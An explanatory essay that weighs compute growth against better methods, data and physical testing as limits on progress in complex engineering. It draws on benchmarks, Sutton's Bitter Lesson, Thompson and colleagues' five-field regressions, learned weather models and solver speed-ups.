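# Growth in computing power and capability on complex engineering tasks

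## Computing power, engineering tasks and what limits them

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that computers can do, and it has grown exponentially for decades. Engineers use it to simulate aircraft, weapons, chips and buildings before anyone builds them, and AI companies use it to create models that attempt engineering work. Skill at hard engineering jobs rises with compute only where compute is what the job lacks, a condition that AI forecasts often leave out. A project can also run short of good methods, test results, site measurements or agreement between the people involved.

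*PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of professional engineering jobs. In one task, an AI must design the overhead services for a hall with 128 electrical equipment cabinets. Cable trays, power busways (enclosed metal bars that carry heavy current), chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers must all pass through one ceiling space without any collisions. The design must supply every row of cabinets and every cooling unit and meet the clearances in the safety codes, and the routes should be short.

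### How much compute there is

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a computation is given in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, runs at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That speed comes from Linpack, a test that keeps the processors busy solving one enormous system of equations. On HPCG, a test whose irregular use of memory is closer to that of many engineering simulations, the same machine runs at 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed, because data reaches the processors too slowly.

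Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The peak performance figures come from specification sheets, so the gain on real work may differ. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for chips that run AI models, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

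Training compute, the operations performed once to create an AI model, has grown much faster than chips have improved. For leading language models, it has risen fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's research summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At its Linpack speed, LineShine would need about seven years to perform that many operations, although AI training can use less precise and therefore faster arithmetic. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so newer models should have passed it if the fivefold yearly trend has continued.

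Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, close to the whole rise in training compute. The match is rough because the two trends cover different years, but Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. A forecast that extends the fivefold trend therefore depends mainly on budgets continuing to grow.

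### Three ways compute enters engineering

The oldest way is to run simulations and searches. For the ceiling, a program proposes routes, an evaluator (a simulator, solver or test that scores a design) checks them, and the program tries again. *Optimal Embedding of Wiring Diagrams in Constrained Three-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) describes a more systematic version for industrial pipes and wiring. The method divides the space into a network of possible segments. A solver then chooses valve positions and routes together, as one mathematical problem, while avoiding obstacles and respecting minimum distances.

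Such searches can become too large for any computer. If each of 20 pipes has ten possible routes, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and a machine that checked 10<sup>18</sup> a second would finish in 100 seconds. With 30 pipes it would need about 32,000 years. Practical programs avoid checking every combination, often by routing pipes one at a time. *Position Paper* (2019), on pipe routing, points out that each pipe then becomes an obstacle for those of lower priority. It also cites an earlier attempt at small plant layouts that found no solution for cases with as few as eight pipes.

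Computing power used to train a model does not go toward any particular ceiling, but it may improve how the model reads drawings, applies codes and writes routing programs on every later job. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments that never become a product. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the computing capacity OpenAI uses grew about 17-fold in two years, and that in 2025 about half of it went to research and training and the rest to running its models.

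Running a model on a task uses inference compute, which is often counted in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. On engineering jobs the model usually works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as code, files and engineering software. The software that supplies those tools and runs the model is its harness. The best combination of model and harness that Han and colleagues tested used an average of 27 million tokens, 63 minutes and $17.18 per job. An agent may spend part of that time writing and running its own search program, so a single limit can involve all the forms of compute at once.

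The price of inference is falling faster than chips are improving. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year for leading models. Chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, which can explain only a small part of that fall. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, may well explain much of the rest, along with price competition. The paper also notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so the price of matching last year's performance can fall even as people spend more to get this year's.

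### What makes an engineering task complex

The International Engineering Alliance's *Graduate Attributes and Professional Competences* (2021), which helps countries recognise one another's engineering qualifications, defines a complex engineering problem as one that needs in-depth knowledge and reasoning from first principles. The problem must also have some or all of six other features: conflicting requirements, no obvious solution, unfamiliar issues, matters that codes of practice do not cover, collaboration across disciplines or interest groups, and many interdependent parts. The ceiling meets this definition, but it does not fully have all six features because codes of practice cover much of it.

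For judging what computing power can do, a complex engineering task is best defined as one that has many interdependent requirements, combines hard constraints with a quality to optimise, draws on several disciplines, needs costly tests and has no single right answer.

Coupling means that a change made for one requirement disturbs others. For example, lowering a water pipe to clear a cable tray may cause the pipe to block a sprinkler. Circuit boards also have coupled requirements, and *RAC* (2026) groups them with factory schedules as "constraint-governed engineering tasks", in which exact constraints must all hold at once. Even without coupling, a designer who gets each of 30 independent constraints right 97% of the time gets all 30 right only 40% of the time.

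A hard constraint is a requirement, such as a safety limit, that a design must meet to count at all. Han and colleagues build this into the score for most of their design tasks:

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if it meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ measures quality, from 0 for a plain compliant design to 1 for the best possible. A design that meets all 30 of its constraints and has a quality of 0.6 scores 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76. If it breaks one hard constraint, p falls to 0.97 and G to 0, so the score falls to 0.39. The ceiling is graded more strictly, and one hard clash or one unserved row of cabinets brings the score to zero.

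Electrical, mechanical and fire-protection engineers each want the same space in the ceiling. *Toward Platform-based Building Design* (2023) lists coordination between a building's mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems as a separate challenge. Many layouts could satisfy all these engineers, so *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work in professional engineering software, uses programs to measure the properties of the agent's design rather than comparing it with one model answer. In optimisation tasks, the programs score quality only after the design has passed every constraint.

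Some engineering tests cost far more than others. A program can repeatedly check a digital model of a ceiling for collisions between parts, but confirming that the model matches the building requires people or instruments on site. The final test of an aircraft or weapon design may require building it.

### Returns to compute, and the binding constraint

Suppose an AI's ceiling layouts score 40 points out of 100 after one hour of computing, 50 after ten hours and 60 after a hundred. This return is log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The score is 40 + 10 log<sub>10</sub>C, where C is the hours of computing. Reaching 100 points would take a million hours if the pattern held.

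Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the result by the same factor. If one hour of computing is enough for a hall of 16 cabinets, ten hours for 32 and a hundred for 64, the factor is two, and the 128 cabinets of the example need a thousand hours. C hours are enough for about 16 × C<sup>0.3</sup> cabinets, because 10<sup>0.3</sup> is about 2.

The two patterns diverge when compute grows exponentially. With five times more compute each year, the log-linear program gains a steady 7 points a year, while the power-law program handles halls about 62% larger each year. Epoch AI's index of general model capability has looked more like the steady gain, rising linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. Reasoning also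 uses more inference compute, so the index alone cannot show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the added compute.

Either pattern can end when something other than compute becomes the limit. The binding constraint is the input that would improve the result if increased, when increasing the others would do little. *Multi-Group Pipe Routing under Permanent Geometric Occupancy* (Deng, 2026) gives a clear example. It tests three search methods on artificial layouts for groups of pipes inside hydraulic valves, where, as in the ceiling, a pipe keeps the space it takes. Priority planning routes the groups in a fixed order and tries other orders when it gets stuck. Priority-based search settles each collision by ranking one group above another. Conflict-based search finds where two groups collide and bars one or the other from that spot, leaving the rest of the layout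 unchanged. The table gives the percentage of the hardest layouts that each method solved within a given time, for two patterns of obstacles with 100 layouts each.

| Method | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-based search | 0 and 0 | 8 and 17 | 28 and 43 | 50 and 62 |
| Priority-based search | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 6 and 5 | 7 and 9 |
| Priority planning | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

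Conflict-based search failed almost entirely because it ran out of time. Priority planning was limited by the method itself, and on about a third of these layouts it ran out of orders to try before the 120-second limit. The runs were short and the layouts far simpler than a real building, but they show that the value of extra compute can depend on the method that uses it.

In real buildings, the limit may be missing measurements rather than computing power. *Agent2BIM* (2026) had AI agents model the existing pipes, trays and sprinklers under a ceiling. Working from images without true scale, the agents matched 12 of 107 components using one kind of input (median position error 113 cm) and 46 using another (median error 46 cm). With properly measured inputs, they placed the fire-protection pipes within 4 cm on average, although cable trays remained difficult with most inputs. The comparison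 varied the measurements and not the compute, so a stronger model might do better with the same images, but it would have to infer any missing scale from something else.

What limits a task also changes as computers get faster. Imagine that designing a ceiling once took 100 hours of computing and 10 hours of measuring on site, and that computers then became a thousand times faster. The job would fall from 110 hours to 10.1, entirely because of faster computers. Another thousandfold speed-up would save only about six minutes, while halving the time on site would save five hours. Statistical work on past progress, such as a study of computing power in five fields that include chess and weather prediction, can therefore establish how much computing power contributed without establishing how much the next increase will help.

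### Three views of the limit

Some argue that computing power determines the rate of progress, because simulation, search and training all improve with scale and the methods that last are those that can use more compute. They expect skill at complex engineering to keep rising with compute, even if each step takes ten times as much as the one before.

Others think better methods matter most, since a good algorithm can solve in seconds a problem that an older one could not solve on any affordable machine. On this view, progress depends on the supply of ideas, and extra compute helps mainly when a method can use it.

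A third group points to physical testing, practical knowledge and coordination between trades, companies and regulators as the limits. If these already take up most of a project's time, faster computing shortens only the small part that remains.

The disagreement is about several questions of fact. How much of the past improvement in aircraft, weapons and chips came from computing, and how much from methods that would have worked on older machines? How often can a simulation replace a physical test? If more training compute lets an AI finish longer software tasks, does it also let it finish longer engineering tasks? Do agents that use more inference compute on a design produce a better one, even on complete jobs where no evaluator gives them feedback? And if AI takes over most of the design work, will the scarce input be compute, or access to test rigs and building sites?

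## The view that computing power drives progress

The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay about AI research. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of the field and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He gave examples but no measurements. A statistical study three years later provided measurements for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure and oil exploration.

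### Sutton's argument

The argument begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A typical research project is too short for the fall to matter much, so researchers plan as if the amount of computing were fixed. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what experts know, such as the principles a strong chess player would teach. This soon improves the program, and the researcher enjoys having understood something. But within a few years, everyone has far more computing power. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, as it has since 2023, an expert rule that was worth a tenfold increase in compute loses its advantage in under six years, unless the program containing it can use the new machines as well as programs without it can.

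Sutton thinks that building human knowledge into a program usually conflicts with using methods that scale with computing power. The knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that make it harder to scale, and encoding it takes time that researchers could spend on methods that do scale. He accepts that researchers could in principle combine the two approaches, but thinks that in practice they become committed to one or the other.

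Rich Sutton thinks two methods, search and learning, can make use of almost any amount of computing power. Search tries many possibilities and keeps the best, while learning adjusts a program in response to data or experience. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive, deep search on special hardware, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed a similar course 20 years later, but its programs also learned by playing against themselves.

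Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In a 1970s competition, statistical programs beat programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while doing much more computation. Neural networks that learn from huge collections of speech later took the statistical approach further. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as that an object is the same wherever it appears in the image.

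These cases support a claim about which methods last, but methods still matter, since search and learning are themselves methods that someone had to make work at scale. Sutton also picked the cases himself and did not count the fields in which expert knowledge kept its value. In these cases, unlike in many engineering jobs, a computer can check millions of attempts at almost no cost, because a chess game has a winner and a recording has a correct transcript. Some engineering work, such as checking a pipe layout for collisions, is also inexpensive to test, but a new aircraft needs expensive flight tests.

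### Sutton's later view of language models

Sutton doubts that his essay is a reason to train ever larger language models, though many people in AI read it that way. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that such models use massive computation, but said they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the knowledge-based approach losing.

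Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas a machine has to find out how the physical world behaves. He also said that the bitter lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

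By 2026 Rich Sutton had come to call language models both a positive and a negative example. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that they had scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, but that its finite size would eventually hold them back. He called synthetic data, training material that programs generate, "a big mistake", arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, down to the friction and wear in a robot's motors. Javed, his former student, added that human experts must decide which synthetic data are good, so the supply of experts becomes the bottleneck. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators against the real world.

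This substantially qualifies the view for engineering. If Sutton is right, extra compute helps most when a system can act in the world and observe the results, which takes a long time for a bridge or a jet engine. His forecast about language models remains unresolved, since the leading AI systems at the end of 2026 still build on them.

Sutton and Javed are working on an alternative. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported in July that their company, Oak Lab, hopes to one day create an AI agent that runs on 20 watts. Sutton calculates that computing which doubles every 18 months improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a design that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already do better than 2,000 watts. Although Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, the plan depends on a new method as well as faster machines.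 He told Sequoia Capital that the field needs "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation".

### Measuring the return in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on how much computing power people used and the results they got. Economists usually measure spending on information technology, which is a poor measure of computing use because a dollar buys more computing every year.

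The chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship and measure compute in positions examined per second. For Go, the team used programs' games against people since 1990 and inferred each program's strength from its opponent's rank and any handicap. For weather, they compared errors in temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US weather agency, with the total capacity of its supercomputers. The protein data come from CASP, a contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured. Each prediction gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matches the measured shape. For oil, they calculated the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry.

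In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute:

performance = a + b log<sub>10</sub>C

Here C is computing power and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The table gives b and R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. The last two columns give the results of a stricter test, which compares changes in performance with changes in computing power.

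| Field and measure | Data points | Gain per tenfold compute | R² | Gain in the test of changes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating points | 31 | 242 | 0.88 | 93 | 0.03 |
| Go, Elo rating points | 104 | 246 | 0.49 | 209 | 0.24 |
| Three-day forecast, error in °F | 22 | 0.33 lower | 0.94 | 0.21 lower | 0.37 |
| Seven-day forecast, error in °F | 18 | 0.30 lower | 0.73 | 0.17 lower | 0.03 |
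| Protein structure, points out of 100 | 5 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| BP drilling success, percentage points | 33 | 43 | 0.85 | 22 | 0.18 |

The first set of results looks like strong support for the view. Compute accounts for between 49% and 94% of the variation, and the fit is close in weather forecasting. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while NOAA's computing power grew by about eight factors of ten. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase, that growth accounts for 2.7 degrees, nearly the whole improvement. The chess figure also has some outside support, because the Deep Blue team expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase when it planned its hardware.

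Thompson and colleagues warn that if chips stop improving, each further gain of this kind will cost ten times as much as the last, because it needs ten times the compute. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson said that the gains from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had been so large that in many applications other kinds of innovation would not make up for losing them.

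### Why each step costs so much

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves, the replies to each and the replies to those. If a player has ten moves to choose from at every turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. A tenfold increase in compute therefore lets the program look one turn further ahead. If each extra turn adds about the same playing strength, strength rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Real programs skip moves that look bad, which makes the multiplier smaller but leaves the growth exponential. The multiplier is far larger in Go, where there are about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess.

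A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how conditions in each box affect its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions creates eight times as many, so a tenfold increase in compute gives a grid only about 2.2 times finer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts went from boxes 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by the same rule took nearly 13,000 times as much computing. Forecasters would like to reach 1 km with more detailed physics, which would take another 2,000 times as much. Because small errors in the starting conditions can grow into large ones, they also run each forecast many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computing by 50 to 100.

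The same arithmetic applies when engineers simulate airflow or stress on a grid. Thompson and colleagues expect their result to extend to much of science and engineering, because so much of it relies on finer approximations, deeper searches and repeated runs. However, they did not test any engineering design task. The closest task they studied was oil exploration, in which computers turn the echoes of artificial shocks into a map of the rock.

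### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Computing power and performance both rose over the period, but so did nearly everything else that affects forecasts and chess programs. Year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power and 94% of the variation in BP's, so anything else that improved steadily, such as satellites or forecasting methods, would fit the results about as well. If better chess methods had added 100 Elo points during each period in which computing power grew tenfold, the regression would still show a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase, even though computing power had contributed only 142 of them. Methods did improve, since a modern chess program would play at about Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer.

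The test of changes deals with part of this problem. If compute is responsible, an unusually large increase in compute should bring an unusually large gain in performance. In chess the gain shrinks from 242 points to 93, and compute accounts for only 3% of the variation. In weather the effect is statistically significant for three-day forecasts but not for longer ones. BP's gain halves. The gain in Go holds up much better, at 209 points. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is harsh because it requires the benefit to appear at once, whereas programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. The test also has few data points outside chess and Go, so the weaker results do not prove that compute had little effect. They do mean that the close fits in the main analysis come largely from two trends rising together.

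The team's argument for causation rests on experiments in the fields themselves. NOAA, for example, can take a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour and let it run for two. If the forecast improves, the agency has evidence for buying a machine twice as fast. The team also notes that the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which would be strange if the extra computing did not help. Thompson told MIT News that forecasts had improved sharply when NOAA installed bigger machines.

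This is good evidence that compute helps, but much weaker evidence that it helps as much as the regression implies, because doubling the running time of one program measures something different from comparing programs written decades apart. Thompson said in the same interview that forecasters had to keep redesigning their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more power, rather than simply running an old program on a faster computer. The paper's conclusion likewise attributes half or more of the improvement to computing power together with the changes in algorithms that it required. A supporter of Sutton can accept that, since Sutton recommends methods that use more compute. But this means the figures of 49% to 94% cannot show how much progress compute would have produced without the new methods.

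An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to separating the effect of compute from that of better methods. The Rosetta@home project, which borrows computing time from tens of thousands of volunteers' machines, applied increasing amounts of compute to the same method of protein prediction. According to the regression table, each tenfold increase added between 0.3 and 0.8 points out of 100. The gain was 0.3 points for the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to serve as a template. The comparison between different systems, which covers the same category, gave a gain of 6.7 points. The appendix's text gives the Rosetta gains as 3% to 8%, about ten times what its table shows, but even 3 points would be less than half of 6.7. Most of the 6.7 points therefore seem to have needed better methods as well as more compute.

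The comparison between systems is fragile because the team could extract computing figures for only five systems from about 200 contest papers. The team had to estimate the compute of one of these, the first version of Google DeepMind's protein-prediction program AlphaFold, as four times that of another program. The test of changes for proteins looks strong in the table, but it uses only four data points.

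The oil result needs even more caution. The study was meant to cover four companies, but it had too little data for ExxonMobil and Total, and it dropped Chevron because the company's recorded success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100% from year to year. That left BP, whose computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. The estimated gain of 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power implies that BP's success rate should have risen by about 228 points, on a scale that stops at 100. It did not because companies drill the easy sites first. The model includes a downward trend of 14 points a year for this growing difficulty, or 294 points over the same 21 years. The 43-point figure thus depends on separating two large effects that nearly cancel and are both closely correlated with time. It is reasonable to conclude that seismic computing helped BP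 find oil, but the estimated size of the gain is little better than a guess.

### Linear on which scale?

Thompson and colleagues summarise their results as linear gains in output from exponential increases in computing power, and they contrast this with the power law that economists usually assume. In the abstract published in January 2023 as *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, they instead describe the finding as "in line with economic theory". The contrast was not very sharp to begin with, because whether output grows linearly depends on the units used to measure it.

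Chess shows this most clearly. The Elo system rates players so that a fixed difference in points corresponds to a fixed ratio of expected results. If one player is D points ahead of another, the odds in that player's favour (counting a draw as half a win) are

odds = 10<sup>D/400</sup>

For D = 242 this gives 10<sup>0.605</sup>, or about 4. If a program is level with an opponent and then gets ten times more compute, it should score about four points for every one the opponent scores. With a hundred times more compute, the odds are 16 to 1. The odds grow in proportion to C<sup>0.605</sup>, a power law. The return appears log-linear only because an Elo rating is already a logarithm. The 246 points in Go would also multiply the odds by about four, although those ratings are converted from Go ranks and may not follow the formula as well. If the true chess figure is nearer the 93 points from the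 test of changes, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by only 1.7.

The paper also fits power laws, which do about as well as the log-linear fits. In weather, the power law accounts for 92% of the variation in three-day errors, against 94% for the log-linear fit. It does better in Go, 63% against 49%, and somewhat worse in chess. The chess exponent is very small, 0.05, because the fit takes the logarithm of the Elo rating itself. The Elo scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing the outcome of any game.

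The choice between the two patterns hardly matters for describing the past, but it matters a great deal for forecasts. If computing power for weather models grew by eight more factors of ten, the log-linear fit would reduce the three-day error from 3.0 degrees to about 0.4. One more factor of ten would bring the error to zero, and further growth would make it negative. The power law, in which each tenfold increase removes about 8% of the remaining error, would leave 1.6 degrees after the same eight factors of ten. The line fitted to protein scores has a similar problem, since it reaches the maximum score of 100 with only about 50 times the largest amount of computing in the data.

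Units also affect how impressive a gain seems. Ten times the computing power reduces the error by only a third of a degree, but by the same fitted lines, a seven-day forecast is about as accurate as a three-day forecast made with a millionth of the computing power. Four extra days of warning may be worth a great deal. The value of a gain also depends on what the user needs. If the average error must be no more than three degrees, an improvement from 3.6 to 3.3 doesn't help, but the next third of a degree meets the requirement. Hard constraints in engineering work the same way, so steady gains from more computing power can look like years of failure followed by sudden success.

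### Learned models and the supply of data

Since the period Thompson and colleagues studied, weather forecasting has moved much of its computing from simulation to training, a shift that had already begun in protein prediction. A program like Rosetta generates many candidate shapes for each new protein and looks for the best. AlphaFold instead uses a neural network trained on shapes that laboratories have measured, along with the sequences of related proteins, and can predict a new shape without a new search. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, also predicts the shapes of proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

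AlphaFold was trained on measured protein structures that biologists had been collecting in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s. Without this data, no increase in compute would have produced the program.

Weather models have changed in the same way. A learned model predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state, without solving the equations of fluid motion, and repeats the step 40 times for a ten-day forecast. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) reports that several such models have matched or passed the accuracy of the best physics-based systems while running orders of magnitude faster, often on a single graphics chip. So the computing power needed to make a forecast fell steeply while accuracy rose. Extrapolating from NOAA's data up to 2017, which showed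 the reverse pattern, would not have predicted this.

A weather model trained to minimise its average error learns to smooth out fine detail, because a sharp feature forecast in slightly the wrong place counts as an error both there and where it actually occurred. Subramanian and colleagues found that part of the improvement in average error at longer range came from such smoothing, and that the physics-based European model they compared against keeps more fine detail. A lower average error therefore does not always mean a better forecast of the small, intense features that do much of the damage.

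Their main experiment is close to a direct test of Sutton's claim. They took a standard neural network design, with very little that was specific to weather, and trained versions of it with compute budgets from 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Errors fell predictably as the budget grew, across the whole range. The best model at the largest budget trained in about six hours on 32 chips and matched GraphCast, a more specialised model from Google DeepMind that had used roughly 15 times as much training compute. General methods that scale did very well here, as Sutton would expect, but the 15-fold saving came from a change of design, which also supports the view that methods matter most.

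The team then trained two larger models, with 5 and 37.5 times the previous maximum, and both were less accurate than the trend predicted. The most likely reason is a shortage of data. The models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 that combines measurements with a physics-based model. The training portion holds about 333,000 hourly snapshots, and the largest model went through them about 14 times. It began to memorise them, and the usual remedies did not restore the trend.

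The largest run used 2.25 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4, so compute was far from its limit when the data ran short. Sutton makes the same complaint about language models and the internet, though here the data are physical measurements.

*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five learned models and also found power laws. For Aurora, the model that gained most from longer training, processing ten times more data cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error fell by a factor of about 1.8. This is a much larger improvement than the 8% per tenfold increase in the older forecasts, but the two are not directly comparable because Yu and colleagues measured six-hour predictions during training. They also counted every snapshot a model processed, including any it had seen before,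 so the result does not show that repeating old data will keep reducing error indefinitely.

Their experiments also show that one input can limit the value of another. Making the Pangu model larger helped little when it trained on 15 terabytes of data and clearly more when it trained on 30. Across the models, using extra compute to train on more data usually helped more than using it to train a larger network. GraphCast used only about 1% of its chips' peak speed, while Aurora used 37%, so the two models would get very different amounts of useful computation from equally powerful machines.

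Satellites, finer grids and additional variables will provide more data, but the hourly record grows by only about 8,800 snapshots a year, however fast computers become. At that rate, collecting ten times what the models train on now would take more than three centuries.

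## The view that better methods matter more than faster machines

Subramanian and colleagues used a different design to match the weather model GraphCast with about a fifteenth of its training compute. Some people think such savings explain more of the history of computing than faster chips do. They argue that many hard engineering calculations became possible because someone found a way to do them in far fewer steps, and that the old methods would still be too slow on today's machines.

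### How a method changes the cost

Computer scientists measure a method's efficiency by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. For a task with n parts, a method that examines every group of three parts takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. One that repeatedly splits the problem in half takes about n log<sub>2</sub> n. The table gives their running times on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

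| Size of problem | n<sup>3</sup> steps | Time | n log<sub>2</sub> n steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 second | 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.00001 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 32 years | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.02 seconds |

The better method is 100,000 times faster at the smaller size and 50 billion times faster at the larger. AI chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year. At that rate, hardware would take 29 years to match the first speedup and 62 years to match the second.

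The method also affects how much a faster machine helps. With ten times the computing power, the n<sup>3</sup> method can handle a problem only 2.2 times larger, while the n log n method can handle one almost nine times larger. Exponential methods gain the least. In the ceiling example, where each pipe has ten possible routes, a computer a thousand times faster can check every combination for only three more pipes in the same time.

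Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the real example of the optimal binary search tree, which stores items so that a program finds the most frequently needed ones in the fewest steps. The obvious way to build one takes exponential time. By their account, one method published in 1971 cut the growth to n<sup>3</sup>, and another from the same year cut it to n log n.

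### Speed-ups in working solvers

Some of the best measurements come from optimisation software. Linear programming finds the best value of a total, such as the lowest cost, when the total and all the constraints are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, so it can represent yes-or-no choices, such as whether a pipe goes through a particular gap. Companies have sold programs for these problems, called solvers, since the 1980s. Old versions survive, so researchers can compare them with new ones on the same computer, which removes the effect of hardware.

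*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that, on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of about 680,000-fold. The true gain was probably larger, because the test cut off runs that took too long, which made the older versions look faster than they were. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar figure, 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart of the solvers' progress from 1990 to 2019 by Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind both, and attributes the speed-up to mathematics and better implementation.

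These gains came from several improvements. Solvers got better at simplifying a problem before starting on it and at finding good solutions early. They also began using cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. Linear programming, which a mixed-integer solver may run thousands of times on one problem, became faster too.

The most quoted example is a production-planning problem from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Over 15 years, the time needed to solve it fell from 82 years to one minute, a factor of 43 million. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives these figures along with estimates for two other calculations. One is solving sparse linear systems,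 large sets of equations with only a few unknowns in each, which engineers use to compute stress or airflow on a grid. The other is the N-body problem, working out how many objects, such as stars or atoms, move under the forces between them. The last row of the table comes from *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015).

| Calculation | Period | Gain from methods | Gain from hardware |
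|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 43,000 | 1,000 |
| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 1 million | 10,000 |
| N-body problem | 30 years | 10 billion | 10 million |
| Mixed-integer programming | About 20 years | 580,000 | 320,000 |

Methods improved more than hardware in every row, although the hardware figure for mixed-integer programming is hard to defend. It measures growth in the peak speed of leading supercomputers between 1993 and 2013, and much of that growth came from connecting more processors, which does little for a solver on an office computer. At the pace of the production-planning example, processors would become 10,000 times faster in 20 years. The paper multiplies the gains from hardware and methods to get an overall speed-up of about 200 billion times, which is probably some 30 times too high.

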